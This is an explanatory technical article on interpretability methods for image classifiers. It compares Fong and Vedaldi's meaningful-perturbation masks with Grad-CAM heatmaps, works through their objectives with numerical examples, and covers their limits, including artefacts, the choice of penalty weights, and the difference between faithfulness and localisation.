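# Meaningful Perturbation and Grad-CAM: Two Ways to Show What an Image Classifier Relied On

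## What do a mask and a heatmap say about an image classifier?

Meaningful perturbation and Grad-CAM are two methods for showing which parts of an image led a trained classifier to its answer. An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Both methods are applied here to convolutional neural networks, which learn their internal settings from labelled photographs. Nobody writes those settings by hand, so a person can see the network's answer but not the reasons for it. Each method produces a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a picture the size of the input in which higher values mark regions that mattered for the score of one class. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a finished network without changing it.

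Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced a method that blurs parts of an image and measures how the classifier's score changes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one that combines signals from inside the network. The resulting pictures can look much alike, but reading them in the same way can lead to mistakes. The reason depends on how the classifier computes a score.

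### From pixels to a class score

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a network whose input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, over the crop. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and the network sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or a channel of the layer. Its values are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. The network then shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, and passes all 96 maps to the next layer, which processes them much as the first layer processed the image. After five such layers, the image has become 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells.

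The maps respond to different things at different depths. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and coloured edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. But one map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background, so not every late map responds to an object.

A cell in a late feature map corresponds roughly to a place in the image because the filters slide across their input, so if the dog moves left, the activity moves left too. But the correspondence is loose. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that the pixels that can influence a late cell usually cover a much larger area than the patch the cell occupies when the small grid is stretched to the size of the image. Grad-CAM relies on this stretching.

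The last layers give up the grid. They take all 9,216 numbers (6 × 6 × 256) as one long list and combine them into a single number per class. That number is the logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$, and it can take any value, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

"Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the two can change separately. If a network gives "train" a logit of 5, "tram" 3 and "bus" 1, the probability of "train" is about 87%. If the logit for "tram" then drops to 1, the probability of "train" rises to 96%, although its own logit is unchanged. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit when they generated images that maximise a class score, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by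 lowering the other classes' logits. Grad-CAM also starts from the logit. Fong and Vedaldi's experiments use the softmax probability, so a mask could in principle lower it partly by strengthening another class, not only by removing evidence for the original one.

### Covering patches and taking gradients

The oldest ancestor of the mask is occlusion, a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus used to test whether their network identified the object itself or just used the surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated this across the whole picture. The recorded probabilities, plotted by position, form a heatmap. In their picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" when the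 ball was still in view.

In their second example, a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strongly active feature map is therefore not necessarily important to the class score, so any method that uses feature maps needs a way to weight them by class.

Occlusion has its own weaknesses. The person running it must fix the size and shape of the patch in advance and run the network once for each position. Covering one patch at a time also cannot show that two regions matter jointly, for example when either of two wheels is enough to keep the score up. Grey is also only one possible *replacement*, the term used here for whatever is put in place of removed pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records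 an early variant that filled the patch with random pixel values instead.

The other precursor uses calculus. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, changing one pixel by a tiny amount lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel gives approximately the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one forward pass and one backward pass, avoiding tens of thousands of separate trials.

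Simonyan and colleagues turned this list into a saliency map by taking the absolute value of the derivative for each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image had three colour channels. They justified this by starting with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They argued that the size of a weight in such a model defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient.

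Four years later Vedaldi, who had co-written that paper, used the same linear classifier to argue against it. The gradient of $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ is $w$ for every image $x$, so Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the gradient cannot count as saliency for a particular image. A two-pixel example is enough to show this, with weights 3 and 1 and $b = 0$.

| Image (brightness of the two pixels) | Score | Gradient | Gradient × pixel |
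|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 10 |
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 3 and 1 | 30 and 0 |

In the first image, the whole score comes from the second pixel, but the gradient map marks the first pixel as three times more important. The map is the same for the second image, where the whole score comes from the first pixel. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this as the difference between a global and a local explanation. The weights describe the model in general, while the products of weight and input describe one prediction.

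The last column of the table shows how the score responds to deleting pixels. Each pixel gets a mask value, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, and the image is multiplied by the mask. The derivative of the score with respect to the mask, taken where every value is 1, is the gradient times the pixel. This fixes the linear case, but deleting a pixel now means painting it black. Mucsányi and colleagues show why this is a problem in their discussion of a related method, where the pixels of a black camera receive no credit although they very probably helped the network recognise a camera. Any method that measures the effect of deleting a region must therefore also specify what replaces it.

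Fong and Vedaldi say the linear problem is reduced but not eliminated in deep networks, and they suggest it may explain why pixel-gradient maps look so diffuse, with strong responses in areas that seem to contain nothing relevant. The gradient correctly gives the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel taken alone, but hardly anyone who asks why a network labeled an image "train" is asking about infinitesimal changes.

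### Editing the image or reading the network

Meaningful perturbation makes large changes to the image instead of infinitesimal ones. It searches for a small region that makes the class probability drop sharply when blurred, and the mask marking this region is the explanation. Grad-CAM keeps the gradient but stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. It uses the gradient to give each feature map in that layer's activations one weight, then adds up the weighted maps and stretches the sum to the size of the image.

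Fong and Vedaldi call their method "model-agnostic", and their mask, unlike Grad-CAM's heatmap, does not depend on any particular layer or architecture. But they find the mask by gradient descent, which requires computing the network's gradient at every step. Someone who can only send images to an online service and read back the scores cannot run the method as they describe it, but could still use plain occlusion.

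| Method | What it examines | Access it needs | Class score in the original work | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Edited images | Scores only | Probability | One run per patch position |
| Pixel gradient | The original image | Gradient back to the pixels | Logit | One forward and one backward pass |
| Meaningful perturbation | Edited images | Gradient back to the mask | Probability | 300 optimisation steps |
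| Grad-CAM | Feature maps for the original image | Activations of a convolutional layer and the gradient back to it | Logit | One forward and a partial backward pass |

Grad-CAM is appealing partly because its maps, as Selvaraju and colleagues remark, resemble occlusion maps but take a small fraction of the computation. A mask, however, comes with an edited image that anyone can feed to the network to see whether the score falls. Grad-CAM produces no such image, so checking its map this way requires a separate experiment.

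### Trains and tracks

People often conflate two things they want from these maps. *Localisation* is how well a map coincides with the object that human annotators have marked. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the network's score depended on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, define faithfulness as whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention. The choice of intervention matters because blurring a region and greying it out may give different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more broadly that every attribution method makes assumptions about what it means for part of an input to be absent.

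A map can faithfully show what a network relied on and still fail to locate the object. Photographs of trains nearly always contain tracks, and Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) observe in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* that a network trained only on whole-image labels has no information from which to learn reliably which of the two is the train. If a network scores "train" entirely from the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and fails the localisation test, because the annotators drew their box around the train. A map that neatly covered the train would pass that test but mislead readers about what the network used.

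*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) reports a similar case, in which a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional design) relied on railway tracks to identify trains. Some of the other images that activated the same internal feature contained no train. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Dammu and Shah diagnosed the reliance from Grad-CAM maps, which they assumed were accurate. Covering the tracks and checking how the score changed would have been a more direct test.

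Trains are not a rare exception. Kolesnikov and Lampert grouped the internal patterns behind a classifier's localisation maps for 1,000 classes and asked an annotator which groups belonged to the object. In 182 classes, at least one group was a distractor, such as the water around a speedboat. Suppressing the distractors, without retraining the network, raised the localisation score for speedboats from 42% to 80%. If the classifier had been using the water, it still did, but the improved map no longer showed it. This clearly helps someone who wants boxes around boats, but it removes the most useful information on the map for someone who wants to know what the classifier depends on.

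Localisation and faithfulness also do not necessarily improve together when the training changes. Akter and colleagues trained a brain-tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps when the scan is flipped or cropped. The share of scans in which the map's highest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and compared two differently trained networks, so it cannot show that localisation and faithfulness generally diverge. It is still enough reason not to use one as a stand-in for the other without checking.

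Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be especially competitive at localisation. The smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score may cover only part of the object. For some networks, it may lie outside the object, as with the tracks under a train.

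## How does meaningful perturbation search for its mask?

Fong and Vedaldi build their method on explanations that make testable predictions. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a network responds to a stated kind of input, or to a stated change in the input. For example, a rule might predict that blurring the front of a train will make the probability of "train" fall sharply, and anyone with access to the network can test this. The rule's faithfulness depends on its prediction error, which can be measured by trying the rule on many inputs and counting how often it is wrong.

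They took the idea from Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, who explains single alerts from a classifier with short rules, for example that the second input value is at most 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi's own first example is a robin detector, with the rule that it answers "yes" exactly when the image shows a robin. The error of this rule is just the detector's error rate, so the rule is not much use to anyone who already knew what the detector was for. Another possible rule is that rotating the image leaves the answer unchanged. If that rule covers only rotations up to an angle θ, it is trivially correct at θ = 0, so the useful version is the one with the largest θ at which it still holds. In general, they look for the rule $Q$ that minimises

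$$\lambda R(Q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Q, x_i, f)$$

where $L$ is the rule's error about the network $f$ on input $x_i$, $R$ penalises rules that are complicated or uninformative, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A mask is a local rule of this kind. It predicts that, for one image and edited versions of it, the class score will collapse if the marked region is removed. The equivalent of θ = 0 is a mask that blurs everything. This will nearly always make the score collapse, but as Fong (2020) points out in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, it identifies no part of the image as important, so the search has to look for a small region.

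Treating explanations as predictions also lets us compare rival ones. In a picture that the network labelled "chocolate sauce" with probability 0.610, the mask marked a spoon, not the jar of sauce. Deleting a box around the jar lowered the probability to 0.351, and deleting one around the spoon instead lowered it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi guess that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars.

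### What happens to a deleted pixel

Fong and Vedaldi consider three replacements: a constant colour, noise and blur. Let $x_0$ be the image, $u$ a pixel, $m(u)$ its mask value and $\Phi(x_0;m)$ the edited image. With constant colour or noise, the edited pixel lies somewhere between a replacement value $r(u)$ and the original:

$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u)=r(u)+m(u)\,\big(x_0(u)-r(u)\big)$$

For constant colour, $r(u)$ is the same average colour everywhere. For noise, it is a random value drawn separately for each pixel. Blur has its own formula:

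$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u)=\int g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x_0(v)\,dv,\qquad \sigma(u)=\sigma_0\,(1-m(u))$$

This replaces the pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where the weights $g$ fall off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$. When $m(u)=1$, the width is zero and the pixel stays as it is. When $m(u)=0$, the width is $\sigma_0$, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels, enough to blur the image heavily. The 2017 paper gives the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps, so the width used here follows *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019).

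Mask values between 0 and 1 delete a pixel partially. At 0.5, the constant-colour version mixes the pixel equally with the average colour, while the blur version averages over a width of 5 pixels instead of 10. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) uses a simpler blur, which mixes the original image with a single heavily blurred copy. The two blurs give the same result at 0 and 1 but differ in between. At 0.5, a sharp edge keeps half its contrast in the mixture, whereas a blur of width 5 smooths it away.

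Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletions that resemble something a camera could plausibly produce, and blur comes closest. But no replacement is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of painting a region green, which may resemble grass closely enough to raise the classifier's probability of "giraffe". Blur, by contrast, removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes in place, so it does not work very well on a seashore or a mountain range, where much of the evidence is in those shapes.

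### The price of deleting

With the replacement fixed, the deletion game is the search for the mask

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\|\mathbf 1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

where $f_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. The term $\|\mathbf 1-m\|_1$ adds up how far each mask value lies below 1, so for a mask made only of zeros and ones it is the number of deleted pixels. The preservation game charges for what the mask keeps and rewards a high score:

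$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

In both games, λ sets the penalty per unit of area. An older method used a threshold instead. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it, Zhou and colleagues cut an image into segments and kept removing the one that lowered the probability least, until the network misclassified what remained. This approximates the smallest set of segments that keeps the probability above a chosen level. A penalty sets no such level, so the size of the mask depends on how the penalty compares with the drop in the score.

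In a made-up example, a network gives an animal a score of 0.90. The head fills 10% of the image and the body 40%. The score is 0.10 without the head, 0.80 without the body and 0.05 without either. The search minimizes λ times the deleted share of the image, plus the score after deletion. The lowest value in each column is in bold.

| Deleted | Area | Score | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 10 |
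|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| Head | 10% | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.105 | 1.10 |
| Body | 40% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Head and body | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.075** | 5.05 |

At λ = 0.5 the best mask deletes only the head. At 0.05 the penalty on area is so small that the best mask also deletes the body, though this lowers the score by only a further 0.05. At 10 the penalty is so large that the best mask deletes nothing. Deleting only the head is best for any λ between 0.125 and 8, which is a wide range, but the network is the same in all three columns and only λ changes. The second mask therefore doesn't prove that the network relies heavily on the body. Fong and colleagues later objected that score and area have no common unit, and fixed the area in advance instead.

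On the same four images at λ = 0.5, the preservation game also singles out the head, but by keeping it rather than deleting it. Keeping everything gives an objective value of 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.90 = −0.40, and keeping everything but the body gives 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.80 = −0.50, the lowest of the four.

### Two dogs

The two games produce different masks when the image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose that two dogs each fill 10% of a picture, and the score for "dog" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.88 with one and 0.05 with neither. With λ = 0.5 again, removing one dog in the deletion game gives a loss of 0.05 + 0.88 = 0.93, which is worse than the 0.90 for leaving the picture alone. Removing both gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the mask has to cover both dogs. In the preservation game, keeping only the two dogs gives a loss of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and keeping just one gives 0.05 − 0.88 = −0.83, so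 the best mask keeps one dog and blurs the other. The blurred dog is also good evidence, but it adds only 0.02 to the score when the other dog is visible.

Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of seals, using Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation procedure. The smallest region that was sufficient on its own contained only part of one seal's face, with whiskers. They thought even a person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the prediction was much larger and included the evidence for all the seals.

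Deletion masks can also be smaller than preservation masks. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives sparser explanations than preservation, because it takes fewer pixels to ruin the evidence for a class than to maintain it. The two findings are compatible because the size of each mask depends on how the network uses the features. If it needs several features together, deleting any one of them is enough, while preservation must keep them all. If the features can substitute for each other, as with the seals, deletion must remove all of them, while preservation can keep just one.

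### Swirls on a cup

The plain deletion game often produces a mask that highlights no evidence. In one example from Fong and Vedaldi, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of an espresso cup, and the score fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In a picture of a maypole, the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, and the score fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000 although the pole was still visible.

These are artefacts, and the objective favours them. A fifth option in the animal example could be a faint pattern that alters 1% of the image and brings the score to zero. At λ = 0.5, the objective would be 0.005 for the pattern and 0.15 for deleting the head, so a search that works properly would pick the pattern.

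Such patterns exist because a network is trained only on natural photographs, and its response to anything else can be nonsensical. Researchers who study adversarial examples search for these inputs on purpose, making tiny changes to an image that change the network's answer. The plain deletion game searches in almost the same way. If the mask has a separate value for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image, the optimiser can adjust 50,176 values, which is enough to draw such a pattern. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet stopped the classifier from recognising the cat.

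Constant colour and noise are the riskiest replacements, because a sharp edge in the mask becomes a sharp edge of colour in the image. Blur mostly removes detail, which makes it harder for the search to create new patterns. The two failures above are consistent with this, since the maypole mask used a constant colour and the cup mask combined all three replacements. Both searches already penalised irregular masks, and the maypole search used Fong and Vedaldi's default strength for that penalty, so the penalty alone does not prevent artefacts.

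### Jitter, smoothness and a coarse grid

Fong and Vedaldi add three remedies to the choice of blur. One is random jitter. At every step of the search, they shift the image relative to the mask by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3 and compute the score for the shifted version. A swirl that works only when it lines up exactly with the rim of the cup will fail after a two-pixel shift, but a blurred head will still be blurred. They argue that explanations are predictors, and a good predictor should hold beyond the single case it was fitted to.

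Fong and Vedaldi also penalise the mask's total variation, which they calculate by raising each difference between neighbouring mask values to the power β and adding up the results. With β = 3, a drop from 1 to 0 in one step adds 1 to the total, while the same drop in four steps of 0.25 adds 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. The penalty therefore favours soft edges and rules out speckle almost completely. On a 28 by 28 grid, a chequerboard of zeros and ones has 1,512 jumps between neighbours. With the penalty weighted at 0.01, as in their paper, these jumps would add about 15 to the objective being minimised, while lowering a probability can reduce it by at most 1.

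The last remedy is to search over a coarse mask of only 28 × 28 = 784 values. The method then enlarges this grid by a factor of eight in each direction to cover the image and smooths it with a bell curve of width 5, so that the mask cannot contain the fine lines that make up most artefacts.

Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, give some idea of how much each remedy contributes, although they tested their own variant of the method. They started with a fully blurred image, restored the original pixels in the order of importance given by the mask, and averaged the class probability over the process. An artefact mask scores low on this test because its pixels contain no evidence for the class. With masks of 224 by 224 cells, dropping the total-variation penalty cut the average from 0.52 to 0.37. With 28 by 28 cells, it fell only from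 0.57 to 0.52. The coarse grid therefore seems to provide a good part of the penalty's benefit on its own.

The remedies also limit what a mask can show. Qi and colleagues needed the finest grid to pick out thin structures such as the legs of a daddy longlegs. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method often gave no clear heatmap for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties. The smoothness penalty may well also keep the search from finding a mask over both dogs, which the deletion game calls for, because two separate holes have two boundaries and each adds to the penalty. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* (2019) reports that the 2017 masks consistently form one connected patch and fail to pick out several objects of the same class. This finding comes from looking at examples,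 in a paper that proposes a replacement for the method, and the two sets of masks explain different networks. Still, two of the paper's three authors had designed the original method.

### The full search

Put together, the objective is

$$\min_{m}\;\lambda_1\|\mathbf 1-m\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);M))\big]$$

$$M(v)=\sum_u g_{\sigma_m}(v/s-u)\,m(u)$$

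The three terms are the area penalty, the total-variation penalty and the class probability averaged over random shifts τ. $M$ is the full-size mask that the method makes from the coarse mask $m$, and $s$ is the enlargement factor.

| Setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| Area weight λ₁ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Total-variation weight λ₂ | 10⁻² |
| Total-variation power β | 3 |
| Maximum blur width σ₀ | 10 |
| Coarse mask and enlargement | 28 × 28 cells, 8 times |
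| Smoothing of the enlarged mask σₘ | 5 |
| Random shift | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Optimiser, learning rate and steps | Adam, 0.1, 300 |

The search needs a starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, say they tried random values and masks filled entirely with 0, 0.5 or 1, but got the best results from a mask that already roughly covered the object. To make one, they blur a disc at the centre of the image, trying radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5. They choose the smallest disc that lowers the score by at least 99% as much as blurring the whole image would. For example, if the original scores 0.90 and the fully blurred image 0.02, the disc has to bring the score down to about 0.03. They then soften the disc's edge to avoid triggering an artefact, and shrink the mask to 28 by 28 cells.

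The two-dog example may explain why this helps. From the untouched picture, deleting either dog alone raises the loss, so a search that takes only small downhill steps may never delete both. If the search starts from a disc that covers both dogs, it can work inwards and restore the parts that did not need deleting.

Each of the 300 steps then goes as follows:

1. Enlarge and smooth the coarse mask.
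2. Shift the image at random and blur it according to the mask.
3. Run the network and read off the probability of the class.
4. Backpropagate from the total cost to the 784 mask values.
5. Let Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value, update the mask, and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

Meaningful perturbation recomputes the gradient at each step, for the image as edited so far, whereas Simonyan and colleagues computed it once, at the original image. In the animal example, the body contributes 0.10 while the head is visible but only 0.05 once the head is removed. A single gradient cannot capture that difference.

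In the search for the "smallest region", the default weights can let smoothness shape the mask more than area does. The area term is a sum over 784 cells, so deleting the entire image adds a penalty of only 784 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.08. With an area penalty this small, the mask for the animal would cover both the head and the body. A square hole of 8 by 8 cells adds an area penalty of 0.0064. Its boundary adds 0.32 if the edges are hard, and still about 0.02 if each edge descends in four equal steps.

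The weights may also need retuning for other networks. Fong and Vedaldi tuned them on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from Google, and found that the masks for two other networks looked slightly worse. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls the method highly sensitive to some of its settings and proposes a variant without the area penalty, the total-variation penalty, the jitter and the fixed stop after 300 steps.

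The search is slow. On a ResNet-50 and a single graphics card, Qi and colleagues measured an average of 14.7 seconds per image with a 28 by 28 mask, compared with less than a second for Grad-CAM. They allowed up to 500 steps, so a search with the original 300 would be somewhat faster. Dabkowski and Gal avoid the search by training a second network to predict masks directly, at more than a hundred images a second. But they had to train a separate masking network for each classifier, on 250,000 images.

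### Why deletion, and when the search fails

Fong and Vedaldi tried both the deletion game and the preservation game, and preferred deletion because its heatmaps looked better. They argue that an image nearly always contains some evidence for the class that a mask can remove. In a difficult image, though, the score may start low, and a preservation mask then has to raise it, which is hard to do without creating artefacts. Deletion probably also gives better heatmaps because it leaves most of the photograph intact, while preservation leaves a sharp patch in a blurred field, which is much less like anything in the training data.

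*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations* also found deletion masks the most detailed and visually pleasing, but a mask's appearance is weak evidence of what the network used. In 2019 Fong and colleagues made preservation their default instead of deletion, with a fixed mask area and the logit in place of the probability.

Fong and Vedaldi report that, in rare cases, the search does not settle on a mask. Their example is a "holster" image in which even a person can barely make out the holster. Numerical instability spoiled the masks for several networks on this image and affected a few preservation masks on other images. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that a failure to converge may be a sign of a poor image.

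A more common problem is that gradient descent stops once no small change to the mask lowers the loss, even though a very different mask may be better. Qi and colleagues tested this by minimising the same kind of loss with a different search direction, one that takes into account what happens on the way to a fully blurred image. With identical weights on the network VGG19, their search reached an average total loss of 0.22 and the original reached 0.33, so the original masks were not the best ones even by their own objective.

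Qi and colleagues also found that methods of this type usually work badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. The first is unsurprising under the default weights. If the probability is 0.005, a mask can lower it by at most 0.005, and the penalty for deleting 50 of the 784 cells is already that large. But when Fong and Vedaldi ran their method on 50 images of sunglasses, they judged by eye that the masks highlighted the glasses in most of them, even though the network classified only four correctly and gave 17 a probability below 0.01.

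## Is the mask the smallest one, the only one, and free of artefacts?

The 2017 objective does not guarantee that a finished mask is the smallest region that matters, that it is the only such region, or that it shows real evidence instead of an artefact of the search. As the animal example showed, even the mask's size depends on λ.

Fong and colleagues object that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so weighting them differently gives different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks.

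### Fixing the area in advance

Their 2019 method, extremal perturbations, no longer trades score against area. The user chooses the share $a$ of the image to keep, and the search looks for the mask of exactly that area with the highest score:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M,\ \|m\|_1=a|\Omega|}\Phi(m\otimes x)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $m\otimes x$ is the image with the deleted pixels blurred, $\Phi$ is the logit of the class, and $\mathcal M$ is a set of smooth masks. This is the preservation game, and a variant of the formula covers the deletion game. Fong and colleagues run the search separately for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, then pick the smallest area that reaches a chosen score $\Phi_0$:

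$$a^*=\min\{a:\Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}$$

By default, $\Phi_0$ is the logit of the untouched image, so the mask shows how little of the image is enough to keep the full score. The threshold is still a choice, but readers can interpret it, unlike λ = 10⁻⁴. In the animal example, the deletion version would give a score of 0.10 for the best 10% deletion and 0.05 for the best 50% deletion. Readers can then decide whether lowering the score by another 0.05 is worth deleting another 40% of the image.

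Gradient descent needs a penalty that pushes the mask towards the chosen area. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from low to high and compare them with a target list of zeros followed by ones. If the mask should keep three pixels out of ten, the target is seven zeros followed by three ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. A mask with the value 0.3 everywhere has the right sum but keeps no pixel intact, so penalising the sum alone would not be enough. With the sorted list, its penalty is 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1. A mask with the sorted values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 also adds up to 3, but its penalty is only 0.04. The penalty therefore fixes the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

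Smoothness comes from the way the method builds the mask. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which flattens small peaks. With weights of 1 for a cell and 0.5 for each of its two neighbours, a lone 1 in a row of zeros shrinks to 0.5. Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

$$m(u)=\max_{v}\;k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

where $\bar m$ is the mask before smoothing and $k$ holds the weights. The lone 1 now stays at 1, and its neighbours rise to 0.5. Fong and colleagues prove that the result never changes more steeply than $k$ does, so every mask has a guaranteed minimum of smoothness. In practice they use a softened maximum, because a true maximum passes the gradient to only one cell at a time.

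The search starts from a mask that keeps everything and takes 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 for all six, compared with 300 in the original method. There is still a weight λ, which now sets the strength of the area penalty. It starts at 300 and doubles twice, which is high enough to make the mask's area match the target almost exactly, so its precise value should matter little. Fong and colleagues say that they removed all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimisation. This is fair for the trade-off between score and area, but the width of the smoothing, the strength of the blur and the list of areas are still choices that can change the mask.

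Fong and colleagues applied the same constraint inside the network, searching for the best set of channels to keep in a 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet. In one example, 25 channels were enough to preserve the full logit.

### More area, more score?

If the network simply adds up evidence, the best mask of a larger area should score at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one. Fong and colleagues found this held for 98.45% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence monotonically.

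This is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem. The search can choose where to add the extra area, so the score should fall only if every addition lowers it or if the search misses a good mask. The test also covers only areas below $a^*$. If it used the six default areas, an image with an $a^*$ of 5% or 10% has fewer than two smaller areas to compare, so it passes automatically.

Beyond $a^*$, keeping more of the image can lower the logit. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher "porcupine" logit than keeping all of it. Either something in the rest of the picture lowers the logit, or the blur itself raises it.

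Each mask comes from its own search, so the 20% mask may not contain all of the 10% mask. The series of masks therefore doesn't necessarily rank the parts of the image by importance.

### The smallest mask found

Fong and colleagues write that no mask smaller than the extremal one can reach the same score. This follows from the definition only if the search finds the best mask at every area, but gradient descent finds local optima. The method also tries only the areas on a list, so if it reports 20%, it has tried 10% but not 15%. Finally, the claim covers only smooth masks under one kind of blur.

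There is evidence that gradient-based methods miss small regions. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches. They looked for small sets of patches that, shown alone, gave a VGG network at least 90% of its confidence in the full image. There are about 8 billion ways to choose ten patches out of 49, so they used beam search, which repeatedly adds a patch to each of a few promising sets and keeps the best. Ten patches or fewer, about 20% of the area, were enough for about 80% of the images. When they ranked the patches by a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or I-GOS, ten were enough for only about 50%. I-GOS is the mask search by Qi and colleagues that reached lower losses than the original method. Reducing it to 49 patches may put it at a disadvantage, but the gap is large.

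In practice, one cannot guarantee that a mask is minimal. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a set of pixels that is enough for the network's top answer and has no smaller subset that is also enough. Checking that a set is enough takes one run of the network, but ruling out every smaller subset is hard, and they describe exact computation as intractable. Even a minimal set might not be the smallest, because a completely different set of pixels could be smaller.

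Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, present TRACE, a search method that fixes the number of regions to keep, much as extremal perturbations fix the area, but uses no gradients. It draws random masks with exactly $k$ regions, scores them, keeps the best and raises the chance of drawing the regions that recur among them. Because it scores whole combinations, it can find regions that help only together, which a search that adds one region at a time may miss. Gu and colleagues call the result the best mask observed within the budget, "not a certified global optimum", a description that also fits the masks of 2017 and 2019.

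### Several answers for one image

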